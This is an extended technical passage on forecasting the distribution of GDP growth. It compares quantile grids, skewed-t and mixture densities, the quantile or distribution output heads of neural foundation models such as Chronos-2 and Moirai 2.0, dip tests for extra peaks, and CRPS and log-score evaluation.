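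The eight shapes have no predictors, so the comparison doesn't test the main advantage of a mixture, that its weights can follow a relationship like the one in the calm-and-stress economy. Schröder's other simulations include predictors, but they test how well an algorithm attributes changes in the forecast to each predictor. They use data from linear models with normal errors, for which straight quantile lines are exactly right.

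The hardest case for density regression was the outlier shape, in which nine-tenths of the observations cluster tightly around 1 and the rest scatter widely around 0. Density regression was still more accurate than the grid by KL divergence at every sample size, but its estimated moments were far worse. With 50 observations, the average squared error in the kurtosis was about 128,000 for density regression and 88 for the grid, and with 500 it was 666 against 375. A sample of 50 contains about five scattered observations, and a component estimated from so few can easily get a very large variance, which hardly affects the density near the centre but dominates the kurtosis.

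Growth data cause a similar problem because normal components have thin tails. Suppose a stress component fitted to 22 quarters has mean −4 and standard deviation 1.5, and then takes in one more quarter with growth of −30, about the rate in the second quarter of 2020. Its mean falls to −5.1 and its standard deviation rises to 5.5, so every later forecast that puts weight on this component becomes much wider. The model can instead use a whole component for that quarter. The fat tails of the directly estimated skewed-t limit the influence of such a quarter, and fat-tailed components could do the same in a mixture.

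## Neural forecasting models that output quantiles or a distribution

A forecasting network turns the recent history of a series, and any predictors, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its last layer, the output head, turns the hidden state into a forecast. A quantile head outputs one number for each quantile level, and a distribution head outputs the parameters of a density. The developer therefore has to choose between quantiles and a density, just as a forecaster with 170 quarters of growth data does.

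### The two training losses

A network with a quantile head minimises the check loss averaged over its K levels:

loss = (1/K) Σ ρτ( y − qτ(x) ), summed over the levels τ

Here qτ(x) is the output for level τ. A network with a distribution head minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for a mixture of normals is

loss = −log Σ w_c(x) × (1/σ_c(x)) × φ( (y − μ_c(x))/σ_c(x) ), summed over the components c

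The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) traces this mixture density network to Bishop's 1994 work. It has the same form as the mixture of regressions, except that the weights, means and standard deviations can be any function of the history that the network can represent.

Extreme outcomes affect training differently under the two losses, because training changes the outputs according to the slope of the loss. The table gives the slopes for a normal forecast with mean 2, standard deviation 1.95 and a 10 percent quantile of −0.5.

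| Outcome | Check loss, slope in the 10% quantile | Likelihood, slope in the mean | Likelihood, slope in the log standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| −10 | 0.9 | 3.2 | −37 |

One outcome of −10 can disrupt a training step under the normal likelihood, but under the check loss it counts no more than an outcome of −1. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toto 2.0* that this robustness has a drawback, because the slope of the check loss gives the direction of an error but not its size. They changed the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, partly for this reason.

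### Why a network's quantiles are not an independent grid

Unlike separate quantile regressions, which share no coefficients, a neural network uses almost all its parameters for every quantile level. If the hidden state has 64 numbers and the head is linear, each level has only 65 parameters of its own per forecast step. An outcome that changes the median forecast in training also changes the hidden state used to compute the 10 percent quantile.

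Sharing a hidden state gives the quantile levels a common source of information, but improving the fit at one level can worsen it at another. Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) weight all levels equally in *Moirai 2.0* and note that a developer could give some levels more weight. Changing the weights changes the shared hidden state and therefore every quantile, whereas separate regressions for each level would be unaffected.

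Crossing remains possible because each level still has its own weights in the last layer. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) mentions the problem in two networks, TFT and Chronos-Bolt. The usual remedy is to sort the outputs, as Khwaja and colleagues do. If the outputs at levels τ < τ′ are q > q′, swapping them lowers the sum of the two check losses by

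(τ′ − τ)(q − q′)

whatever the outcome turns out to be. With outputs of 2.3 at level 0.4 and 2.1 at level 0.5, the saving is 0.02. Sorting therefore never worsens the average check loss.

Alternatively, the head can output the lowest quantile and a positive gap for each further level, for example log(1 + exp(u)) for an unrestricted output u. The quantiles then increase with the level by construction, during training and afterwards.

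To forecast several steps ahead, Moirai 2.0, a network from Salesforce, extends the history with each of its nine quantiles in turn, forecasts nine quantiles from each extended history, and takes the quantiles of the 81 results. Quantiles computed this way are always in order, but the procedure treats nine quantiles as an equally weighted sample and so loses the tails, as the equal-weights method does. For a random walk with standard normal steps, the true 10 percent quantile two steps ahead is −1.81, but the 81 values give −1.37.

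Tests of real networks fit this calculation. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that this kind of branching made long forecasts overconfident. When the network produced only 16 or 32 steps at a time, the share of outcomes inside the forecast intervals was often at least 15 percentage points below the intended level. Longer output blocks, which need fewer rounds of branching, reduced the error.

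### Networks that give any level

An implicit quantile network takes the quantile level τ as an input. At each training step, the developer draws τ at random between 0 and 1 and minimises ρτ( y − q(x, τ) ), so the network learns the whole quantile function. The user can then simulate from the forecast distribution by feeding in random levels. *Aurora-X* (2026) describes a network with about a billion parameters that takes any level between 0 and 1 as an input. The quantiles from an implicit quantile network can still cross unless the network's form makes q increase with τ.

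A spline quantile network outputs the quantile function itself as a chain of straight segments. Its output layer gives a starting value, the levels at which the segments meet, and a positive slope for each segment. This resembles an interpolated grid of quantiles, except that the network predicts where the segments meet.

The choice matters for narrow troughs. In the economy with a recession peak at −2 and an expansion peak at 3, the true density in the trough falls to 0.013. The 19-level grid gives 0.03 there, while a segment from level 0.19 to level 0.21 would give 0.017. The straight segments also end at finite values at levels 0 and 1, so the tails need a further assumption.

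### What current foundation models output

A time-series foundation model is a network trained once on millions of series from many fields, then applied to new series without refitting. This makes large networks usable on short macroeconomic samples. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) describe Amazon's 120-million-parameter model in *Chronos-2*, but they advise comparing it with statistical models when the data are monthly or less frequent and the history is short.

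The table covers five prominent families. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes Google's model, Toto comes from the software company Datadog, and TiRex is built on a recurrent network.

| Model | Levels it outputs | What the first version output |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 21: 0.01, then 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and 0.99 | Probabilities of bins |
| TimesFM-3 | 9: 0.1 to 0.9 | A point forecast |
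| Toto 2.0 | 9: 0.1 to 0.9 | A mixture of Student's t distributions |
| Moirai 2.0 | 9: 0.1 to 0.9 | A mixture of several distributions |
| TiRex | 9: 0.1 to 0.9 | Quantiles |

All five models now output quantiles. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) explains that the first Chronos divided the possible values into bins and estimated a probability for each, which gives a histogram.

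Liu and colleagues replaced Moirai's mixture because they found it less effective and more complicated to train, and they add that likelihood training can suffer from collapsing or exploding variances. Khwaja and colleagues also replaced Toto's mixture, reporting that it became numerically unstable as they built larger models and diverged when predictions approached zero. Ansari and colleagues prefer quantiles because they impose no parametric form, while Jain and Sen give no reason for their choice.

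Some foundation models still produce a distribution. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys training losses and lists Lag-Llama, which is trained with a likelihood loss, and Sundial, which is trained with flow matching. A flow-matching model learns to turn random noise into possible outcomes, so its forecast is a set of draws.

Quantile outputs also suit the way these networks rescale their data. Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0 compress large values with an inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm far from zero. Inverting this transform turns the 10 percent quantile on the compressed scale into the 10 percent quantile on the original scale. Converting a density also requires a factor that accounts for the change of scale, and inverting the transform on a mean doesn't give the mean on the original scale.

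*Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which tests TimesFM-3 against classical models, notes that the widest interval TimesFM-3 can form from its nine quantile levels is the 80 percent interval. A user who wants the 5 percent quantile of growth would have to extrapolate. Chronos-2 outputs 21 levels, including the 5 percent quantile, and interpolates linearly between them.

Ansari and colleagues write that quantile regression can capture multimodal shapes, but whether it does depends on the quantile levels. The next table uses the true quantiles of the recession-and-expansion economy at both sets of levels.

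| Range of levels | Density from nine levels | Density from Chronos-2's levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.05 | none | 0.04 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | none | 0.07 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The density built from nine quantile levels only rises, so it loses the recession peak even though every quantile is exact. Attaching a normal tail below level 0.1 would not restore the peak. The density built from Chronos-2's levels rises, falls and rises again.

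### Experiments that change the output layer

Liu and colleagues report the most direct comparison of the two losses. They built Moirai 2.0 in stages and scored each stage on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. At one stage they changed only the loss, from the mixture likelihood to the quantile loss. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which measures the accuracy of the median, fell 12 percent, from 0.85 to 0.744. The CRPS fell 5 percent, from 0.58 to 0.553.

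The stage-by-stage results do not support the abstract's claim that most of the improvement came from the new decoder-only architecture and the multi-step quantile procedure. The architecture lowered the MASE by only 2 percent and the CRPS by 0.5 percent, and the quantile procedure lowered them by 1 and 4 percent. New training data lowered the CRPS by 10 percent, more than the change of loss did.

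Sampling noise in the mixture forecasts explains little of the gain from the quantile loss. Moirai typically estimated the quantiles of these forecasts from 100 random draws, which raises the average check loss at the nine levels by about 1 percent for a normal forecast.

Adler and colleagues trained new heads on the hidden states of five pretrained networks. Each head predicted a normal distribution, a Student's t, a mixture of four distribution families, or nine quantiles. The researchers measured calibration on six datasets, including shopping, crime and blood glucose, as the average gap between each quantile's level and the share of outcomes below that quantile. The quantile, Student's t and mixture heads were about equally well calibrated. The normal head was worse, and its intervals were consistently too wide.

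The developers originally trained all five networks with quantile heads, which should have favoured the quantile head, but the Student's t and mixture heads matched it. The quantile loss therefore seems to have no general advantage in calibration once the distribution is flexible enough. However, the test covers only levels 0.1 to 0.9, so it does not compare the heads in the tails.

He and Zhang (2026), in *Heads, Not Backbones*, compared three output heads on monthly S&P 500 returns from 1871 to 2023: a point forecast, a normal distribution and a mixture of four normals. They trained each head with four network designs. To turn the point forecast into a density, they added normal noise with the same spread as the training errors. The gains below are relative to one of the point-forecast networks.

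| Head | Average gain in CRPS | Share of outcomes inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast with normal noise | −0.1% | 96% |
| Normal | 1.2% | 88 to 96% |
| Mixture of four normals | 3.6% | 88 to 93% |

The mixture had the best average, but its advantage is uncertain. The largest single gain was 6.4 percent, and the bootstrap interval for that network runs from −2.3 to 3.9 percent. The interval excludes 6.4 because the two figures average the five test periods differently, so the results must have varied a great deal between periods. The ranking also reversed on Treasury yields and the euro-dollar exchange rate. The mixture improved forecasts of 12-month-ahead returns during the 1970s stagflation by 13.9 percent but worsened one-month-ahead forecasts in the 2008 crisis by 5.3 percent.

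These returns have fat tails, with a kurtosis of about 6, and a mixture can represent fat tails without a second peak. The gain is therefore stronger evidence for flexible tails than for multimodality. He and Zhang did not test a quantile head.

*Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) finds that mixture density networks reliably recover separate peaks of a distribution, with much less data and computation than models that turn noise into draws. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026) uses simulated series with bubbles. After an extreme value, the true forecast density has one peak where the bubble collapses and another where it continues. The paper judges by eye whether each method recovers both peaks, so it does not measure the size of any error. Neither experiment settles whether a quantile head or a mixture head finds extra peaks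 better.

### Benchmarks that score the training loss

Benchmarks mostly rank foundation models by averages of check losses. Ansari and colleagues report the scaled quantile loss on fev-bench and the weighted quantile loss on two other benchmarks, including GIFT-Eval. Both metrics approximate the CRPS but adjust differently for the scale of each series. When a quantile network is trained at the levels the metric uses, its training loss matches the metric apart from scaling, so the metric favours networks trained on that loss. The 5 percent gain in Moirai's ablation was measured with this kind of metric.

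Quantile losses also mix calibration with accuracy. On the glucose data, Adler and colleagues found that ARIMA, a classical linear model, was the best calibrated by weighted quantile loss but not by the direct measure of calibration. *TiRex-2* (2026) trails Chronos-2 by only 1.8 points in skill score on fev-bench, so even a small built-in advantage can affect a ranking.

The recession-and-expansion economy shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose two forecasters with unlimited data both fit a normal distribution, which is the wrong shape. One maximises the likelihood and the other minimises the check loss at the nine levels.

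| | True distribution | Trained on likelihood | Trained on check loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Average check loss at nine levels | – | 0.685 | 0.672 |
| Expected log score | – | −2.22 | −2.35 |
| Chance of negative growth | 20% | 19% | 8% |

The second forecaster scores 2 percent better on the benchmark. Its narrow distribution fits the expansion peak closely, which lowers the check loss at most of the nine quantile levels, but it understates the chance of negative growth by more than half.

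## Checking whether skewness and extra peaks are real

Whether a skewed-t is good enough depends on whether forecast distributions have more than one peak. Most of the evidence comes from US GDP growth when financial conditions are tight. Adrian and colleagues (2019) interpreted the long lower tail in these quarters as left skewness. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2021) reported in *Multimodality in Macrofinancial Dynamics* that the distribution is close to normal in ordinary times but gains extra peaks when financial conditions tighten sharply. Other economists think the data can be explained without skewness or extra peaks.

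### The kernel estimates

The 2021 paper does not use quantile regressions. It estimates next quarter's growth and financial conditions jointly, given this quarter's, by kernel smoothing, and simulates forward for longer horizons. In a simplified version with one predictor x and outcome y, the kernel estimate is

f(y | x) = Σ K((x − xₜ)/h) × k(y − yₜ₊₁) / Σ K((x − xₜ)/h), summed over all quarters t

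K is a weight that shrinks as a past quarter's predictor value gets further from x, h is the bandwidth that sets how fast the weight shrinks, and k is a small bump centred on the growth that followed that quarter. The forecast is a weighted average of these bumps, so it can have any number of peaks.

The weights also mean that a forecast made in a crisis relies on few past quarters. Suppose the predictor is normal, K is a normal curve and h is half a standard deviation. With 170 quarters, the forecast at the average predictor value uses the equivalent of about 100 equally weighted quarters. At three standard deviations above the average, it uses the equivalent of about four. If two of those were followed by a slump and two by a recovery, the density would have two peaks. The actual NFCI has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, so the forecast probably uses somewhat more than four,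 but the quarters with the tightest financial conditions still come from a few episodes.

Adrian and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect extra peaks. Multimodality arises naturally in their model, where financial intermediaries face a constraint that binds only occasionally. They note that the US economy has historically moved quickly to the "good" mode, and conjecture that poor policy could prolong periods with several modes.

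### The same peaks in the quantile regressions

Mitchell and colleagues kept the 2019 quantile regressions, with the same data and two predictors, and changed only the step from quantiles to density. Their interpolated densities for 2008 have several peaks. A skewed-t fitted to the same regressions can have only one peak, so it has to represent the extra peaks as stronger skewness.

The two readings differ most in a crisis. The table uses the calm-and-stress economy again, where growth is normally distributed around 3 in calm periods and around −4 in stress, and tighter conditions make stress more likely.

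| Financial conditions index | Weight on stress | Skewness of growth |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1% | −0.8 |
| 0 | 5% | −1.5 |
| 1 | 18% | −1.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.0 |

Skewness is most negative when stress is unlikely but possible, and it disappears when stress and normal conditions are equally likely. A forecaster who tracks only skewness would therefore wrongly conclude that risk is falling as a crisis deepens. In the US data, the interpolated densities are less negatively skewed during the global financial crisis than the skewed-t densities, as we would expect if the interpolated densities had extra peaks.

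Part of the 2008 result may be an artifact of in-sample forecasting. A quantile regression with three coefficients passes through at least three observations, and quarters with extreme predictor values are the most likely to be among them. If the regressions at two neighbouring quantile levels pass through the same crisis observation, the two fitted quantiles for that quarter are equal, and the interpolated density has a spike at the growth rate that occurred. Forecasts made only with earlier data cannot have this problem, and Mitchell and colleagues found the evidence of several peaks "somewhat more muted" in such forecasts.

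Kobayashi and colleagues are more dismissive of the peaks. They applied the same interpolation to quantile forecasts for 18 countries and showed densities for Australia, Japan and the United States in two arbitrarily chosen quarters, 2014Q3 and 2023Q3. They attribute the peaks in these densities to the interpolation method, without testing this. The US was not in recession in either quarter, so the explanation is plausible for those quarters, but it doesn't settle what happened in 2008.

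### Hartigan's dip test

Counting peaks is useless for an interpolated grid because sampling error almost always produces extra ones. A normal density is almost flat between levels 0.35 and 0.65, and a 19-level grid divides this range into six gaps. With 170 observations, the sampling error in each gap is about a third of the density, so the six estimated heights come out in nearly random order. The chance that six heights in random order rise and then fall without a second peak is 32 in 720, or about 4 percent. The forecaster therefore needs to know whether the extra peaks are large enough to matter.

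Hartigan's dip test measures their size through the distribution function. A distribution with one peak has a distribution function that is convex (its slope rises) up to the peak and concave (its slope falls) after it. The dip is the distance from the sample's distribution function Fₙ to the nearest function G of that form:

dip = min over one-peaked G of [ max over y of |Fₙ(y) − G(y)| ]

For example, suppose half of all outcomes are spread evenly between −4 and −2 and the other half between 0 and 2. The nearest one-peaked distribution is uniform between −5 and 3. The gap between the two distribution functions reaches its maximum at −2, where the true one is 0.5 and the uniform one is 0.375, so the dip is 0.125. The largest possible dip is 0.25, which occurs when outcomes take only two values, each equally likely.

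Even a sample from a one-peaked distribution has some dip, so the test compares the observed dip with the dips of simulated one-peaked samples. The original test simulates from a uniform distribution, whose samples have large dips, and this makes the test conservative. Mitchell and colleagues use Cheng and Hall's 1998 calibration, which accounts for how sharply the density curves at its main peak.

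The working-paper simulations by Mitchell and colleagues with 25 observations best show how the test performs under difficult conditions. The table shows how often the test rejected a single peak at the 5 percent significance level.

| True shape | 19 levels, T = 25 | 19 levels, T = 50 | 99 levels, T = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 34% | 12% | 65% |
| Negative skew | 32% | 10% | 63% |
| Positive skew, fat tails | 30% | 8% | 59% |
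| Two peaks | 91% | 86% | 96% |
| Three peaks | 96% | 95% | 99% |

Even with only 25 observations, the test detected true peaks more than 90 percent of the time when it used at least 19 levels. The paper says detection improves with sample size, but with two peaks and 19 levels the detection rate fell to 86 percent at 50 observations before rising again. False peaks were common at 25 observations but absent at 250, so the paper concludes that they are a danger only in very small samples. The two-peaked shape is easy to detect because its peaks are five standard deviations apart.

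### What the test leaves out

Mitchell and colleagues then ran the test on their density forecast for each quarter. It rejected a single peak far more often when the regressions included the NFCI, especially during recessions. This is the main statistical evidence that the extra peaks are real.

The p-values account only for simulation noise, because the test's sample consists of simulated draws from a forecast built on a single set of estimated quantiles. The test can therefore establish that the estimated density has more than one peak, but not that the true density does. Mitchell and colleagues note that a bootstrap could account for estimation error in the regressions, but that researchers in this literature do not use one.

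This makes the p-value depend on the number of draws, which is arbitrary. With N draws and a uniform benchmark, the test rejects a single peak at the 5 percent level when the dip exceeds roughly 0.5/√N, which is 0.035 with 200 draws and 0.0035 with 20,000. Suppose the true density has one peak, but sampling error gives the estimated density a dip of 0.01. The test would usually fail to reject a single peak with 200 draws and reject it with 20,000, although the GDP data are the same.

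The simulations allow for estimation error, since each one re-estimates the quantiles from a new sample, but they have no predictors. When a predictor is z standard deviations from its mean, a sample of T quarters is only about as informative as T/(1 + z²) quarters would be without a predictor. For 170 quarters, that is 34 at two standard deviations and 17 at three. A forecast for a severe crisis is therefore closer to the simulations with 25 observations, where a third of the one-peaked samples failed the test, than to those with 250.

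Estimation error would also produce extra peaks mainly in recessions and mainly in models that include the NFCI, because the NFCI is far from its mean mainly in crises. This pattern therefore doesn't show that the peaks are real. Mitchell and colleagues found that the density changes shape rapidly outside recessions too, and suggest that the NFCI is a weak predictor, so that small movements in it can change the shape a lot.

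### Symmetric densities with a moving variance

Outcomes pooled across many quarters can have a long lower tail even if the density in each quarter is symmetric. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2020), in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, point out that much of the evidence for asymmetry shows only that downside risk varies more than upside risk. They instead use a vector autoregression, in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables, with a variance that changes over time. An invented example shows how two normal distributions can produce this long lower tail.

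| | Calm conditions | Tight conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and median | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5% quantile | −0.3 | −3.6 |
| 95% quantile | 6.3 | 6.3 |

When conditions tighten, the 5 percent quantile falls by 3.3 points. The 95 percent quantile does not move, because the lower mean offsets the higher standard deviation. If conditions are tight in 15 percent of quarters, growth over all quarters has a skewness of −0.3, although every forecast is symmetric. If the forecasts themselves were skewed, the median would fall by less than half as much as the 5 percent quantile. A forecaster who estimates only the 5 and 95 percent quantiles therefore cannot tell skewed forecasts from symmetric ones.

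Models that estimate asymmetry directly provide some evidence that skewness is real. Delle Monache and colleagues attributed most of the movement in expected US growth to asymmetry, and Iseringhausen found that tighter financial conditions raised near-term downside risk across 11 countries. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino used other tests and found only weak evidence of skewness.

### How precisely the data determine each moment

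In *When Is Growth at Risk?* and its supplement, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) examined how much can be learned from the available data about the skewness and kurtosis of growth. They estimated a parametric model whose moments change over time and measured the uncertainty around each one. They concluded that moments other than the conditional mean are poorly estimated, and that no predictor they considered gives robust and precise advance warning of tail risk. Financial variables added little information beyond that in indicators of real activity.

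The usual large-sample formulas show why the higher moments are harder to estimate. The table assumes 170 independent quarters of normally distributed growth and moments that change linearly with one predictor.

| Moment | Standard error, predictor at its mean | Standard error, three standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, in standard deviations of growth | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Variance, relative to its true value | 11% | 34% |
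| Skewness | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Kurtosis | 0.38 | 1.19 |

An estimated skewness of −1 in a severe crisis would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero. Fat tails and overlapping year-ahead observations would increase the standard error further. For example, when Mitchell and colleagues removed the cutoff in the original code, they had to plot the one-quarter-ahead skewness of the skewed-t fitted to US data on a scale from −60 to 40, instead of −3 to 2.

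These results weaken the claim of left skewness more than they support a symmetric distribution, because wide standard errors are compatible with large skewness, no skewness, or several peaks.

### Switching between regimes

In *Understanding Growth-at-Risk*, Caldara, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues (2021) explain the same facts with a Markov-switching model, in which the economy moves between a regime with high growth and low volatility and one with low growth and high volatility. The probability of switching depends on real-time indicators of financial and macroeconomic conditions. They present the model as a natural interpretation of the quantile regression results.

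A forecaster who doesn't know next quarter's regime has to average the two densities, and the average may have only one peak. Suppose growth is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 in the good regime, and with mean −1 and standard deviation 4 in the bad one. With a 30 percent chance of the bad regime, the forecast density has a skewness of −1.0 and only one peak, because the bad regime is too spread out to form a second. The switching model can produce left-skewed or two-peaked forecasts, depending on how far apart and how volatile its regimes are. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that quantile regressions cannot identify the economic mechanism behind the shape they describe.

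### Missing predictors

The shape of a forecast density for growth depends on which predictors the forecaster includes. In the economy with a recession peak at −2 and an expansion peak at 3, suppose a monthly indicator would reveal which of the two is coming. A forecaster who includes it always gets a normal density, centred on −2 or 3, while one who omits it gets two peaks, and each density is correct given the information the forecaster used.

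Mitchell and colleagues raise an objection to both their own result and the original one. With better predictors, the whole density might shift left in a recession instead of growing a longer tail. To test this, they replaced the NFCI with two factors from Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, one for global economic conditions and one for financial information unrelated to the first. The separation matters because the NFCI is highly correlated with a factor built entirely from non-financial variables. The new predictors made the forecasts more accurate. The working paper reports that the densities looked more symmetric in recessions, while the journal version says only that they "perhaps look a little more symmetric". Both versions still report some evidence of several peaks.

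Surveys provide evidence that involves neither the NFCI nor quantile regression. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2023), in *From Fixed-Event to Fixed-Horizon Density Forecasts*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Mitchell and colleagues report that the combined densities for GDP growth had several peaks around business cycle turning points such as the Great Recession, though such periods were rare and short. These peaks may reflect disagreement between the component densities, because combining densities can create peaks. For example, the equal-weight average of two normal densities with means 0 and 3 and standard deviation 1 has two peaks, although each component has only one.

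### Checks a forecaster can run

The easiest check is to change the quantile levels. Mitchell and colleagues compared 4, 19 and 99 levels for 2005 and 2008, and found that going from 19 to 99 did not change how the densities looked. This is limited evidence that the shapes are real, because the 99 levels include the original 19 and the regressions at those levels are identical, so any peak as wide as a gap in the smaller grid has to reappear. Shifting the whole grid, for example to 0.075, 0.125 and so on, is a better test because it moves the edges of the gaps. A peak that depends on two estimates happening to lie close together will often shrink or move.

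Changing the quantile levels still uses the same sample, so the forecaster should also resample to see how stable a trough is. This means drawing blocks of consecutive quarters with replacement, keeping each outcome with its predictors, then re-estimating every regression and rebuilding the density for the quarter of interest. The blocks should be long enough to keep a recession together. Resampling adds noise, so the resampled densities will have more small peaks than the original. The forecaster can then measure the trough's stability by how often one of similar depth appears in the same place.

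A different resampling exercise gives a p-value that accounts for estimation error:

1. Fit a one-peaked model to the real data, such as a normal density whose mean and log variance depend on the predictors.
2. Keep the real predictors and simulate a new growth series from this model.
3. Run the full procedure on the simulated series and compute the dip of the density for the quarter of interest.
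4. Repeat many times, and record the share of simulated dips that are at least as large as the real one.

If that share is 30 percent, estimation error alone could easily have produced the peaks. The real and simulated densities need the same number of draws so that this number doesn't affect the comparison. For year-ahead forecasts, the simulation should generate quarterly growth and average it, so that the errors overlap as they do in the data. Repeating the exercise with a skewed-t as the one-peaked model shows whether a long tail could be mistaken for a second peak.

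Adding predictors checks whether the shape comes from missing information, but each new predictor makes the estimates less precise. With the NFCI three standard deviations from its mean and a second, uncorrelated predictor two away, 170 quarters of data provide about 12 quarters' worth of information. Extra peaks that appear after adding predictors are therefore suspect unless the forecaster also shrinks the coefficients. Peaks that disappear are more informative, provided the shrinkage hasn't flattened them.

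Finally, the forecaster can fit a mixture of regressions and compare it with a one-peaked density estimated on the same data. A mixture with two components may still have only one peak. Two equally likely normal components with the same standard deviation form two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. If one component has a probability of 20 percent, the means have to be about three standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a recession component with that probability would need a mean about 6 points below that of the expansion component.

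The comparison should use held-out data, because a mixture almost always fits the sample used to estimate it better, and the usual likelihood-ratio tables do not apply when the second component may not exist. Leaving out one recession at a time and scoring both models on the quarters around it tests the disputed feature. The sample from 1973 to 2015 contains only six recessions, so if the mixture scores better only when the 2008 crisis is held out, the evidence for it comes from one episode.

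## Comparing the finished forecasts

Forecasters usually rank finished density forecasts by the CRPS or the log score. A quantile grid is enough to compute the CRPS approximately, but the log score needs a full density.

### The CRPS as an average of check losses

The CRPS is the integral of (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² over all z, where y is the outcome. Below the outcome, the integrand is F(z)². This equals the integral of 2τ from 0 to F(z), which covers every level whose quantile is at or below z. A level τ whose quantile lies below the outcome is therefore counted for every z between Q(τ) and y, and contributes 2τ(y − Q(τ)) in total. Above the outcome, the integrand is (1 − F(z))², and the same argument gives 2(1 − τ)(Q(τ) − y) for each level whose quantile is above the outcome. Both expressions are twice the check loss, so

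CRPS = 2 ∫ ρτ(y − Q(τ)) dτ, taken over all τ from 0 to 1

The earlier normal forecast, with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, had a CRPS of 1.99 when growth turned out to be −1. Computing the check loss at 19 levels, from 0.05 to 0.95, joining the results with straight lines that fall to zero at levels 0 and 1, and doubling the area under the lines also gives 1.99. Doubling the average of the 19 losses instead gives 2.09, and doubling the average loss at just the four levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95 gives 1.33. Scores of this kind are comparable only when every method uses the same levels.

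The log score, by contrast, depends heavily on how the forecaster fills the gaps and tails. Suppose the estimated quantiles are those of a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 3, and growth turns out to be −10. With a normal tail below the 5 percent quantile, the log score is −10.0. With a Student's t tail with four degrees of freedom, fitted to the same two lowest quantiles, it is −7.3. Switching between these tails changes the CRPS by less than 1 percent. A single very bad quarter can therefore change how the log score ranks methods, even when their estimated quantiles are identical.

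### What a missing peak costs

The CRPS has the opposite weakness, because it barely changes when a forecast misses a peak. If the true distribution function is G and the forecast is F, the expected score is

E[CRPS] = ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz + ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz

The first term is the score of a perfect forecast, and the second is how much worse F scores. If F misses a peak, it misplaces probability by only a short distance, so F stays close to G and the second term is small.

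The earlier pair of distributions shows how small the difference can be. Both have the same four quantiles, but one is normal and the other has two peaks in its middle half. The table gives the expected scores when the two-peaked density is true.

| | Forecasting the true density | Forecasting the normal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.734 | 1.750 | 0.016 |
| Log score | −2.34 | −2.54 | 0.20 |

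The normal forecast's CRPS is 0.9 percent worse than the true density's. The difference in log score is equivalent to the true density being 22 percent higher than the normal density at the outcome, on a geometric average.

For a normal forecast with standard deviation 3, an error of 0.4 points in the mean worsens the CRPS by 0.016, about as much as missing both peaks. For the log score, the error would have to be 1.9 points to do as much harm as missing the peaks. Estimating a three-coefficient regression for the mean from 170 quarters produces an average error of about 0.4 points, so ordinary estimation error is enough to match the effect of missing both peaks on the CRPS.

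A small difference in average score is not always hard to detect, because both forecasts face the same outcomes and most of the variation in their scores cancels. If every quarter had this two-peaked density, the average difference would reach two standard errors after about 36 independent forecasts under the CRPS and 27 under the log score. But the evidence for extra peaks in US growth comes mostly from recessions. If only one quarter in ten had them, detection would take about 400 quarters under the CRPS and 300 under the log score, even with no estimation error. An evaluation sample of 90 quarters is therefore too small to detect the difference reliably with either score.

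### US growth, 1993 to 2015

Mitchell and colleagues compared the interpolated grid with the skewed-t on out-of-sample forecasts of US growth. They re-estimated the regressions each quarter on all data since 1973 and scored the forecasts from 1993 to 2015, including 92 one-quarter-ahead forecasts. Every quantile method used the same two predictors, current growth and the NFCI. The skewed-t had a CRPS of 1.27 one quarter ahead and 0.98 one year ahead. The table shows each method's CRPS as a ratio to the skewed-t's and its log score as a difference from the skewed-t's, so a CRPS ratio below 1 or a positive log score difference means the method did better than the skewed-t on that measure.

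| Method | CRPS, one quarter | CRPS, one year | Log score, one quarter | Log score, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated grid, ordinary regressions | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Interpolated grid, Bayesian | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Interpolated grid, Minnesota prior | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Equal weights, Bayesian | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −1.27 |
| Kernel density | 1.03 | 1.04 | −0.03 | −0.09 |

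The interpolated grids are 1 to 2 percent better than the skewed-t under the CRPS, but none of the differences in either score is statistically significant. If the true density had two peaks like those in the invented example in every quarter, the CRPS gain would be about this size, but the log score would also improve by about 0.20 per forecast, less the grid's estimation error. The best grid gained only 0.02, so such peaks are unlikely to be present in every quarter. If extra peaks exist in US growth, they are rare or small, or the grid estimates them too imprecisely to improve the forecast.

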